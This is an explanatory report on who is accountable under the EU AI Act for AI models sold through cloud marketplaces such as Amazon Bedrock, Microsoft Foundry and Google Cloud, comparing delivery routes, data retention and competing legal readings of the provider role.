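# Who is accountable for AI models sold through cloud marketplaces

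## How cloud platforms sell access to AI models

A cloud model marketplace is a catalogue on a cloud company's platform from which organisations can call or install AI models made by many companies. The best-known are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that rent out computing power from their own data centres around the world. A business that already keeps its data and software with a hyperscaler can use an AI model through the same account and pay for it on the same bill, sometimes without dealing with the company that trained the model.

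Selling a model through a cloud platform puts a third company between the model's maker and its user. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 gives most of its duties to makers and users, and there are several competing views on what the company in the middle owes. This report uses three terms for the parties, none of which names a legal role. The developer is the company that trains a model. The host is the cloud company whose platform gives customers access to it, whether or not the host built the model itself. The customer is the organisation that uses the model through the host, or builds software on it.

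### What the catalogues hold

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs Bedrock, which it describes as a fully managed service, meaning that AWS looks after the machines and the customer only sends requests. AWS says Bedrock has more than 100 models. Its *Models at a glance* gives the figure as "hundreds" but lists about 140 entries from 19 developers, including Amazon. The other developers include OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which compete with Amazon's own models, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

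Google Cloud says its catalogue, Model Garden, has more than 200 models. It now calls the surrounding platform the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, "the evolution of Vertex AI", though many people still use the old name. Microsoft's published figures differ. Microsoft (2025) announced more than 10,000 models at its Build conference, up from about 1,800 the year before, while Microsoft's training module *Explore the model catalog* lists over 1,900. Different counting rules probably explain much of the gap. Microsoft classes the vast majority of its models as "from partners and community", so the total depends heavily on how many of those are included.

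Microsoft's other class is models that it sells directly. It offers its own support for these models and reviews them internally against its Responsible AI standards, an in-house code for AI products. Models from partners and the community come with their own licences and prices. Microsoft's commitments can therefore be quite different for two models in the same catalogue.

Customers have practical reasons to buy this way. AWS advertises that they can swap one model for another without rewriting code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Claude on Google Cloud* that spending on Claude counts towards any amount a customer has already committed to spend with Google. Developers also benefit, because they can list the same model with several hosts at once. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) observe in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that most platforms do not appear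 to demand exclusivity.

### Four ways to deliver a model

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Running the model, known as inference, means loading the weights onto specialised chips, entering a request (the prompt) and collecting the answer. Someone may also keep records of the prompts and answers, called logs. Cloud platforms and model repositories have four main arrangements for who holds the weights, who runs the computers, who keeps the logs and who signs the contract with the customer.

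In a host-run service, the host puts a copy of the developer's model on its own machines and sells access to it. For example, AWS operates the whole Claude in Bedrock service, and according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic's staff "have no access to the inference infrastructure".

In a developer-run service, the developer operates the model, while the host checks the customer's identity, takes the order and sends the bill. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes such an arrangement, in which Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts, and AWS handles login and billing. The host may still own the computers, which makes the arrangement easy to mistake for a host-run service.

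With self-deployment, the customer does more of the work. The customer picks a model from the catalogue and installs it on machines rented from the host. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Marketplace* offers more than 100 models for self-deployment, in addition to the main Bedrock list. The customer subscribes to a model and deploys it to an endpoint (an address that receives requests) managed by another AWS service. AWS splits the price into a software fee for the developer, which can be zero, and a hosting fee that depends on the type and number of machines. According to Google Cloud, a model self-deployed on its platform runs inside the customer's own cloud project and private network, and the customer has full control over that environment. Many self-deployed models are open-weight, meaning the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

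Finally, a customer can download the weights of an open-weight model from a public repository such as Hugging Face and run them on any hardware it chooses. Meyers and colleagues note that Hugging Face offers even more models than the hyperscalers but lacks their computing infrastructure. They also note that a developer that sells access through an interface can monitor customers and forbid certain uses, but gives up most of that control once it releases the full model.

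| Way of delivery | Who holds the weights | Who runs the computers | Who keeps the logs | Who signs the contract with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-run service (Claude in Bedrock) | The host, with a copy from the developer | The host | The host, if anyone; some developers set conditions | The host, often with the developer's terms on top |
| Developer-run service (Claude Platform on AWS) | The developer | The developer, sometimes on the host's machines | The developer; the host has billing and identity data | The developer for the model, the host for the account and the bill |
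| Self-deployment (Bedrock Marketplace, Model Garden) | The customer's cloud account | The customer, on machines it rents from the host | The customer | The host for the machines, the developer for the software licence |
| Download (Hugging Face) | The customer | The customer | The customer | Often nobody; the customer accepts the developer's licence |

One model can fit several rows. Bedrock lists Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 as a host-run model, but a customer that accepts Meta's licence can also download it or install it on rented machines. Knowing which model a customer uses is therefore not enough to tell who has the logs.

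### One model by seven routes

Claude Opus 5, which AWS began to sell in July 2026, is available under several different arrangements. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 but still offers Opus 5 directly and through AWS, Microsoft and Google, each of which has two versions. AWS customers choose between Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Microsoft Foundry customers choose between "Hosted on Azure" (Microsoft's cloud) and "Hosted on Anthropic", and Anthropic operates the model in both cases, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Google Cloud sells a "Google managed" and an "Anthropic managed" version. In the Google-managed version, Google operates the service, invoices the customer and governs how data is handled, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

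| Route to Claude Opus 5 | Who runs the model | Whose machines | Who sends the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic directly | Anthropic | Machines that Anthropic manages | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon's | Amazon |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's | Amazon |
| Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Microsoft |
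| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google's | Google |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google's | Google |

The Claude Platform row needs a qualification because, for customer workspaces created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic may still process requests and store data outside Amazon's cloud.

The platforms also differ in how they retain data. AWS (2026) offers Opus 5 on Bedrock with zero data retention by default. According to AWS's *Data retention*, this means that AWS writes no prompts or answers to durable storage and passes none to the developer. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS have to ask Anthropic for zero retention, as they would if they bought from Anthropic directly. In Foundry's Azure-hosted version, Anthropic keeps retained prompts and answers on Microsoft's machines, including any that its safety systems have flagged for Anthropic to review, but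 stores safety scores, identifiers and usage data on its own systems.

For models that Google classes as "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Opus 5 is in this class only when a customer uses it within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for security work. Every version of Claude Fable, Anthropic's more capable line, is always in the class.

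Whether a model's developer can see customers' prompts can change within months and differ between cloud platforms. In June 2026, customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to agree that AWS would share their data with Anthropic. By October, AWS had stopped requiring this. It instead kept prompts and answers within AWS for up to 30 days and reviewed them itself, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Google still required Fable 5 customers to share their data with Anthropic. These details come from the companies' own documentation, which describes how the services are designed and is no substitute for an audit.

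The company that runs a model is also not always the one whose contract covers its use. To sign up for Claude Platform on AWS, a customer accepts Anthropic's licence agreement and commercial terms as well as the AWS customer agreement. AWS calls the product a third-party offering, excludes it from its own compliance certifications and audit reports, and tells customers that they are "solely responsible for performing their own due diligence". Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor for Claude in Foundry and as the provider of the service-level agreement, which sets out how reliably the service will run. Google runs the Google-managed version of Claude itself, but the customer's use of the model falls under Anthropic's commercial terms or another agreement with Anthropic.

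Even the seller's identity can be unclear. Anthropic lists billing for Bedrock as a native AWS service. But AWS's *Claude Opus 4.5*, which covers an older Claude model in Bedrock, describes a third-party model that AWS offers and bills through AWS Marketplace, its store for other companies' software, with the charges under the developer's name. A lawyer deciding who supplied that model to whom would find support for either reading.

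### The roles in the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company's role depends on what it does. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that "makes an AI system available on the Union market". Cloud documentation makes the term "provider" confusing. The "Provider" column in the Bedrock catalogue lists only the names of developers.

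The Act also distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. Because this is hard to measure, the European Commission uses an indicative test, which Meyers and colleagues describe: a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. For example, a program that uses the model Claude Opus 5 to sort job applications is a system, and the Act's rules on high-risk uses apply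 to that program.

Meyers and colleagues describe the Act's design as a chain of three layers: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers or other operators. They argue that the Act barely addresses platforms that offer many developers' models at once. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, the think tank that published their paper, lists Amazon and Microsoft among the project's supporters, and both have an interest in how the law classifies such platforms. However, the Act's wording supports the paper on this narrow point. Its definition of a distributor covers systems, whereas the cloud catalogues mostly offer models, which is one reason the host's role is disputed.

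These rules take effect in stages. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, listed by use in Annex III, were also due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts or toys, the start has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

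*EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that a system on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It adds that the amending Regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, sole supervision over AI systems whose general-purpose model comes from the same company or corporate group. A hyperscaler that sells an assistant built on its own model would therefore answer to the AI Office for it, while national authorities would still supervise systems that a software firm builds on another company's model.

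### A bank, a vendor, a host and a developer

For example, a bank in an EU country might want to score loan applicants. It buys scoring software from a specialist vendor instead of training its own model. When someone applies, the software sends their details, perhaps with a summary of recent bank transactions, to a large language model. A developer trained that model, and the vendor accesses it through a hyperscaler's platform. The model returns an assessment, the software turns it into a score, and a loan officer at the bank sees the score and decides whether to approve the loan.

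The four parties are the bank, the vendor, the host and the developer. The bank has a contract only with the vendor, and it may not know which model its software uses. The vendor has a contract with the host and, depending on the route, also accepts the developer's terms. The host and the developer have their own agreement, which neither the vendor nor the bank is likely to see.

The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness among the stand-alone high-risk uses in Annex III, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud. The scoring software is therefore a high-risk AI system, and the duties attached to it start in December 2027. The competing answers differ on which of the four parties owes each duty and who has the information to carry it out.

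The vendor's choice of cloud platform changes the facts that determine who is accountable. If the vendor calls Opus 5 through Bedrock with the default settings, nobody at Anthropic sees the applicant's details and AWS does not store them. If it moves the same software to Foundry, Anthropic becomes the processor of those details, although the loan officer sees no difference. Some banks seem to care about this. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, quotes a Reddit comment from a practitioner whose client, "a big Dutch bank", does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. The quote appears in a passage about Anthropic's role as data processor and the lack of a European data zone for Claude on Foundry. One anonymous comment is thin evidence of what banks generally do, but the facts behind the complaint appear in the companies' own documentation.

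A vendor whose scoring software is on the market before December 2027 has a reason to leave it unchanged, because a substantial modification would bring it under the high-risk rules. But the vendor may not be able to do so if the software uses a hosted model, because hosts and developers retire old models on their own schedules. Google sets the retirement dates for the Google-managed Claude, and they can differ from Anthropic's. When the model is retired, the vendor has to connect the software to another one, and someone then has to judge whether the product is still the same system.

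## The case that the developer is the provider and the host only a sales channel

On the simplest view, selling a model through a cloud platform does not change who is accountable for it. The company that trained the model is its provider under the AI Act, and the host is only a sales channel. In the loan example, the developer would owe every duty that the Act attaches to the language model, the vendor would owe the duties attached to the scoring software, and the host would have no provider duties for either.

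This answer has the best support in official text. Its main source is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the AI Act's rules on these models took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that reads the Act differently takes a risk. The guidelines cover only the AI Act, not other EU laws such as those on liability.

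### The definition of a provider

Paragraphs 49 to 59, on who counts as a provider, start from the Act's definition. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A model is placed on the market the first time anyone makes it available in the EU, which means supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity. A company outside the EU, such as an American developer, can be a provider, but it must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Some open-source models are exempt from this requirement.

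A host that sells another company's model fits this definition badly. AWS did not train Claude Opus 5 or commission it, and customers know the model by the name Anthropic gave it. The definition also contains nothing about who owns the computers, processes the prompts or sends the bill. On this reading, Anthropic is the provider on all seven routes to Opus 5.

The word "first" also supports the argument. If a developer already sells its model directly in the EU, a host that later adds the model to its catalogue is not the first to make it available. Meyers and colleagues make this point, writing that it "would not seem correct" to treat a platform as the provider of a model it hosts if customers can get the model by other means. This leaves open the case of a model that reaches Europe only through one host.

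The better argument for treating the developer as the provider rests on the words "for distribution". When a developer gives a host a copy of its model to sell to European customers, the handover looks like a supply for distribution. The developer would then have put the model on the market before any customer sent a prompt. An opponent could reply that a handover between two American companies does not happen on the EU market. The guidelines come close to settling this with their rule on models supplied outside the EU, which makes the developer the provider unless it has opted out.

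### Repositories, cloud services and the two-party chain

Paragraph 51 gives four examples of who the provider is. A company that develops a model and places it on the market itself is the provider. If a company has another firm develop a model on its behalf and then places it on the market, the company that ordered the model is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to an online repository run by someone else is also the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

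The repository example is the closest of the four to a cloud marketplace. The repository's owner stores the model's files, shows the model to the public and lets users download it from its servers, but does not become the provider. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, concludes that uploading a model to a repository "does not transfer provider status". Supporters of the sales-channel view would say the same of a model that a developer lists on Bedrock or Foundry.

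The examples also show that, even on this view, a host can be the provider of some models in its catalogue and only the seller of others. When Amazon sells a model that it trained, Amazon is the provider. A hyperscaler would also be the provider if it paid another firm to train a model and sold that model under its own brand. Under paragraph 56, a company that builds its own model into its own AI system owes the duties for both.

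Paragraph 53 then lists nine ways to place a model on the market, including through a software library, an application programming interface (API, a connection through which one program calls another), a public repository, a physical copy, a copy on the customer's own infrastructure and a mobile app. Another is making a model available for the first time "via a cloud computing service". Supporters can argue that the cloud is therefore one more sales channel, like a disk or a download, and that the provider is the developer who sells through it, not the company that hosts it.

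That reading is reasonable, but the list supports it less than it may seem to. The examples describe how a model reaches the market, not who brings it there. Making a model available via a cloud computing service could describe either a developer that sells its model through a cloud company or a cloud company that sells a model it has obtained.

Under paragraph 57, an "upstream actor" that develops a model, or has it developed, and first makes it available to a "downstream actor" on the EU market is the provider of the model. A downstream actor that builds the model into an AI system and sells that system may be the provider of the system. These descriptions work well when a developer deals directly with a software vendor. In the loan example, the developer supplies the vendor through the host, which matches neither description because it did not develop the model and does not build the scoring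 software.

Supporters can take the host's absence to mean that it has no duties as a provider, but the Commission may have been thinking of two companies, not three. Some academic writing leaves the same gap. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a journal article on how the Act divides duties, sorts the main actors into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, with no obvious place for a company that only hosts a model.

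### Which duties a host could carry out

A more practical argument is that a host could not do most of what the Act requires of a provider. According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, a provider must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, its training, testing and validation data, and the computing resources and energy used. It must also give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their systems, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

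A host that receives a finished file of weights has little of this information, because the weights do not come with a list of the web pages, books and images used to train the model. A copyright policy written by the host would cover training that the host did not carry out. Meyers and colleagues argue in general terms that platforms whose main function is to distribute models "could likely not" fulfil many of these obligations, and the Commission's list supports their argument.

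If every cloud company that sells Opus 5 were its provider, the Commission would also receive several sets of documents about the same model, all depending on what Anthropic had told its hosts. Meyers and colleagues accept that it can be useful, before a product goes on sale, to give one company the main responsibility and avoid duplicated compliance.

But a company is not exempt from a duty just because it cannot perform it. A host could require the documents from the developer by contract and refuse to list a model without them. As the next case shows, the Commission is willing to make a company the provider of a model even if the company has never seen the training data. The argument from training data is good evidence that lawmakers had developers in mind, but weaker evidence that a host can never be a provider.

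It is also harder to apply to the most powerful models, because some of the duties concern how the model is run. Providers of models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. In Bedrock, that infrastructure belongs to Amazon, and Anthropic's staff cannot get into it. With zero data retention, Anthropic does not see the prompts either. So the developer lacks some of the access it needs, just as the host lacks the training records. Developers can deal with part of this through their contracts with hosts, as Anthropic did when it made human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5. But the developer would still have the duty and would depend on the host to perform it.

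### Why a host is probably not a distributor

A host that is not the provider might still be a distributor. Meyers and colleagues see a difficulty here, because the Act's definition of a distributor covers only AI systems and the platforms mostly offer models. A shop that sells a lift containing AI would be a distributor, while a cloud company that sells access to a large language model seems to fall outside the definition.

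This leaves hosts with very few duties as sellers of models, which suits Amazon and Microsoft, two of the paper's supporters. The Centre on Regulation in Europe states that they bear no responsibility for the paper's contents. Awkwardly for them, the paper also says it would be strange to regulate "a pure repository platform like HuggingFace" in the same way as a commercial platform. It says a platform's role should depend partly on how far it supervises or curates the models it offers.

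The exemption has limits. Cloud companies increasingly sell finished products as well as models, and Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that many now offer AI agents that customers can use directly. Because agents are AI systems, a host that sells another company's agent to European customers looks like a distributor on a plain reading of the definition, even if the model inside the agent comes from the same catalogue.

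Schnurr gives the host a role that the sales-channel view does not allow for. He calls a cloud company an "intermediary input supplier" because it gives customers access to the model and may add its own tools. The builder of a high-risk system has a contract with this supplier and may have none with the model's developer. If he is right, Article 25 of the Act could apply to the host without making it a provider. That article requires companies that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help they will give. Meyers and colleagues, including Schnurr, had been less sure in 2025, when they wrote that the article did not necessarily apply to platform operators. Schnurr's later paper also had Microsoft's support.

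### A repository is different from a running service

The most serious weakness in this view is that it extends reasoning about repositories to services like Bedrock. A repository stores files that the developer decides to upload under a licence it chooses, and whoever downloads them has to find the hardware to run them. In a host-run service, the host keeps the model working, answers each request, charges for it and decides what to log. Google even sets the retirement date for its managed version of Claude. None of the European Commission's examples of a provider involves another company running the developer's model and selling the answers.

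The four ways of delivering a model therefore fit the Commission's examples to different degrees.

| Way of delivery | Closest example in the guidelines | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A developer uploads its model to another company's repository | Exactly |
| Developer-run service | A model becomes available through an API or a cloud service | Well, because the developer supplies the service itself |
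| Self-deployment | A copy of the model goes onto the customer's own infrastructure | Fairly well, though the customer rents the machines from the host |
| Host-run service | A model becomes available through a cloud service | Loosely, because the example does not identify who supplies it |

The weak fit in the last row may not matter, because the legal definition depends on who developed the model and under whose name it reached the market, and running the model on the host's own machines changes neither. A supporter of this view can therefore drop the comparison with repositories and rely on the definition, which is the stronger argument anyway. The supporter cannot cite the repository example as if the Commission had already decided the case of Bedrock. The guidelines also require a case-by-case assessment of every example, including the easy ones.

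How much a host supervises its catalogue may matter more than who owns the hardware. By Meyers and colleagues' criterion, Microsoft could be a curator for the models it reviews and sells directly, and something like a repository for models from partners and the community.

Hosts themselves at least partly favour this view. IONOS's *EU AI Act*, a documentation page for the German cloud company's customers, names the developers of the open-weight models IONOS offers as their providers, though it also assigns IONOS a role. A host's description of its own duties has little legal weight.

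Early enforcement is also consistent with this view. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies train models and sell them directly, so nobody would have doubted that they were providers. These requests do not show who would be treated as the provider when the only seller in Europe is a host.

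### When the developer has excluded the EU

This view assumes that the developer is willing to be the provider in Europe. Paragraphs 58 and 59 of the European Commission's guidelines deal with developers that are not. If a developer first supplies its model outside the EU, and another company then builds the model into an AI system and sells that system in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the system is. The Commission says it does this to make sure that all general-purpose models used in the EU comply with the Act. The developer is the provider even though it never sold anything in Europe itself.

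The developer is the provider unless it has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in systems meant for the EU. In that case, the downstream company that built the system is the provider of the model.

Suppose that a developer publishes a model's weights in the United States under a licence that forbids all use in the EU. A cloud company hosts a copy and, despite the licence, offers it to European customers as an endpoint with no application around it. The vendor in the loan example builds its scoring software on this endpoint and sells the software to the bank. Several parties could be considered the model's provider, but there is a problem with each candidate.

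The developer is the candidate that the sales-channel view would choose, but it has clearly excluded the EU, so paragraph 59 releases it.

Read literally, paragraph 59 makes the vendor the provider, because the vendor integrated the model into a system and placed that system on the EU market. A small software company would then have to document a model it can reach only over a network, and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. If the model had taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the vendor would presumably also have to evaluate it for systemic risks and secure the physical infrastructure, which belongs to the host. The relief for open-source models would probably not help, since it requires a licence that freely allows use and distribution, and this licence forbids both in the EU. Even where the relief applies, the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish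 the training summary.

Paragraph 59 probably does not apply to the host, even though the host brought the model to Europe and has far more resources than the vendor. According to recital 97 of the Act, one of the explanatory notes before its articles, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A bare endpoint is therefore probably not a system, and the host has not integrated the model into one. The Act's definition of a provider also seems to exclude the host, because the host did not develop the model. But the vendor did not develop the model either, and the Commission is prepared to treat it as a provider. Anyone who defends paragraph 59 has to explain why the development condition is flexible for the company that builds a system but strict for the company that supplies the model.

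The other possibility is that the model has no provider. A court that applied the definition strictly could hold that the Commission went too far in paragraph 59, since under the Act only someone who develops a model or has it developed can be its provider. The model would then be in use across the EU with nobody responsible for documenting it, which paragraph 58 is supposed to prevent.

The literal reading produces other odd results. If a hundred vendors build systems on the same endpoint, all of them might be providers of the model, or perhaps only the first, because a model is placed on the market only once. A bank that called the endpoint directly to build a tool for its own staff might also become the provider of a general-purpose AI model, since paragraph 59 covers systems that a company puts into service.

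A careful host would avoid this problem by blocking European customers or negotiating a separate licence. A separate licence that allowed sales in the EU would make the developer the provider again, at least for sales under that licence, because its exclusion of the EU would no longer be unequivocal. The problem is therefore likely to arise mostly with open-weight models, which a host can obtain without negotiating.

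Real licences may also be less clear-cut than this example. A licence could refuse rights to companies based in the EU but allow people there to use products that others have built on the model. That developer has excluded some distribution, but it would struggle to show that it had excluded use, because it plainly expects its model to be used in Europe. The guidelines do not explain whether an exclusion can count against one customer and not another, or whether a developer must act when it learns that hosts ignore its terms.

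EU lawmakers have kept a similar exemption for makers of AI systems. According to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the law firm Steptoe's summary of the 2026 changes, the original provider of a system must help a company that later becomes the provider of a high-risk version, unless the original provider expressly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. In both cases, a sentence in a contract or licence can move duties to a company that knows less about the technology.

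### Whether the Commission has changed its position

The European Commission's page for the guidelines lists only the July 2025 text. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a 30 July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, announces new guidance on general-purpose AI, so paragraphs 49 to 59 may no longer be current. The Digital Omnibus on AI changed the Act itself in July 2026, but its best-known changes concern high-risk systems.

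The European Commission also plans to publish guidelines in 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, the sequence of companies that contribute to an AI product, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. These would be the natural place to address hosts. In June, Schnurr (2026) described them in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* as still in development.

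However, a Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists guidance on high-risk requirements, including the value-chain duties in Article 25, as open for consultation until 23 June 2026. This may be a loose description of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* from May 2026, which cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the obligations of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

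According to Uuk, by 24 November the Commission had published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which was on the same list of plans. It does not seem to have published final guidelines on the value chain by then.

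## The case that the host is a provider too

Even if the developer is the provider of a model under the AI Act, the host may be the provider of an AI system built around it. The Act has separate duties for providers of AI systems, and a host that runs a model on its own machines and sells access under its own brand has arguably built such a system.

### The IONOS position

IONOS, a German cloud company, publicly takes this view of its AI Model Hub, a service that sells access to open-weight models. *European Union AI Act*, a page in the company's documentation, says that the hub is an AI system and that IONOS is its provider because IONOS runs the models on infrastructure it operates, offers the service under its own name, and gives customers access through its own API. IONOS applies this position to every model in the catalogue, "irrespective of whether we modify it".

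The developers remain the providers of the models. IONOS leaves the technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary to them, links to what they have published, and does not verify that it is complete. IONOS treats its customers as deployers, who may become providers of systems of their own. If the vendor in the loan example used the hub, it would be both a deployer of IONOS's system and the provider of the scoring software.

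A company that accepts a legal duty is usually more believable than one that disclaims it, because accepting it costs money and invites questions from regulators. IONOS has taken on at least one cost by marking the hub's output as AI-generated since 1 December 2026. But the other duties are light for an ordinary system, and a reputation for strict compliance may help IONOS, which advertises its German data centres. The page cites no regulator or court to support its reading.

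### Whether a running model is a system

The Act's wording gives IONOS some support, because an AI system has to turn inputs into outputs. A file of weights can't do that until someone loads it onto a computer, whereas a hosted model is already taking requests and returning answers. The host's settings can also affect those answers, so the service is more than a neutral container for the file.

The Act also defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, "both for direct use as well as for integration in other AI systems". So a system need not be a finished product, and a service that software vendors build on could qualify. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the provider of the system and the provider of the model can be different companies, each with its own obligations.

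The remaining argument rests on recital 97, which counts a user interface among the components that turn a model into a system. The European Commission's help desk for the Act applies this to AI agents, saying they will typically be systems because they usually have some form of interface. By the same reasoning, a host's API and web console might be enough to turn a model into a system.

The objection is that this reading would turn nearly every model on sale into a system. Anthropic sells Claude directly through an API, so it would be selling a system too, and the Act's distinction between models and systems would matter only for downloads and physical copies. Recital 97 also counts against this reading, because it lists APIs among the ways to place a *model* on the market. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models likewise give supply through an API and a chatbot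 on a website as separate examples. The recital's example of a component that a model needs to become a system is a user interface, which a person looks at, while an API connects one program to another.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which cover the Act's Article 50 rules on disclosing AI-generated content, contain a possible dividing line. They treat a company as a provider if it offers a generative application under its own name to consumers or businesses that can use it directly, including businesses that integrate it into their existing processes "without the need for modifications or additional components".

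A chat window in a cloud console would meet this test because staff can use it as soon as they log in. It is less clear that an endpoint would if the vendor still has to write prompts, connect the bank's data and build a screen for the loan officer. A host might therefore be the provider of a system when it sells the chat tool, but only a seller of the model when it sells the endpoint behind it. This argument is narrower than IONOS's and easier to defend, although the guidelines are not binding and deal only with transparency.

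IONOS's broader reading would solve the earlier problem of small software vendors having to document models they have never seen. When a developer has clearly excluded the EU and a host sells the model there anyway, paragraph 59 of the 2025 guidelines treats the company that integrates the model into a system as the model's provider. If a bare endpoint is already a system, that company is the host instead of the vendor. But IONOS might not welcome this, because for any model whose developer had excluded the EU, it would itself owe the documentation, copyright policy and training summary that its page assigns to developers.

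### What the label would add

For a system that is not high-risk, a provider's duties are few, but some would matter to a host. The most familiar is Article 50(2), which requires the provider of a generative system to mark its output in a form that software can detect. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, though according to Orrick, systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If Bedrock or Foundry is a system in its own right, its host would have to meet the applicable date.

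The new prohibitions could cost a host more. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and whose design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible. Because the ban applies to AI systems, a host that offers an open-weight image model with no filter could break it if the hosted model counts as a system. If the host only sells a model, the ban would fall on whoever builds a system with it.

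Treating the host as a provider would also help the vendor in the loan example. A general-purpose service is not high-risk in itself, but it becomes high-risk when the vendor turns it into a credit-scoring tool. Article 25 then requires the original provider to help the vendor. Since the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing.

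IONOS could hardly use the exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses, because it offers its APIs on the same documentation page as building blocks for high-risk applications and lists credit as an example.

A vendor may be able to get some of this help without proving that the host is a provider. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies that require a written agreement under Article 25(4), which strengthens Schnurr's suggestion that the article applies to hosts. But the article lets the parties decide the agreement's terms, and a small vendor has little bargaining power against a hyperscaler.

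Critics of the host-as-provider view can also object that it would duplicate work. If the vendor's software writes letters to loan applicants, the vendor is the provider of a generative system and must mark the letters, and the host would also have to mark the same text as it leaves the hub. The European Commission reasonably answers that a system's provider may rely on a marking method that an upstream model provider or another company has built in, as long as the method meets the legal standard. The system's provider must still be able to demonstrate compliance, so one company can do the marking while several remain responsible for it.

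The objection is even weaker for documentation. Only the host knows which filters it applies, which version of the model it runs and when it changes either, so its documentation would not repeat the developer's. A stronger objection is that the vendor would have to deal with two sets of documents and work out which company caused a fault.

### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google say about their role

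None of the three largest hosts has made a declaration as broad as IONOS's in the documents described here. Amazon calls itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" in a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The report concentrates on Nova, Amazon's own family of models. "Deployer" probably has its everyday meaning there, since it describes a company that uses AI across its businesses.

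Under the Act, a host is usually not the deployer of a model that its customers call. The European Commission says that a deployer is whoever decides to use a system and for what purposes, and that a deployer does not necessarily need technical control over how the system runs. By that test, the vendor or the bank is the deployer, even though Amazon owns the machines.

AWS calls the companies behind the Bedrock catalogue, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon itself, "leading providers", but probably not in the legal sense that would fit the sales-channel view. AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025) also advertises an independent certificate for Bedrock under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A company would be unlikely to seek such a certificate for a service in which it only took orders, although the certificate does not determine anyone's role under the Act.

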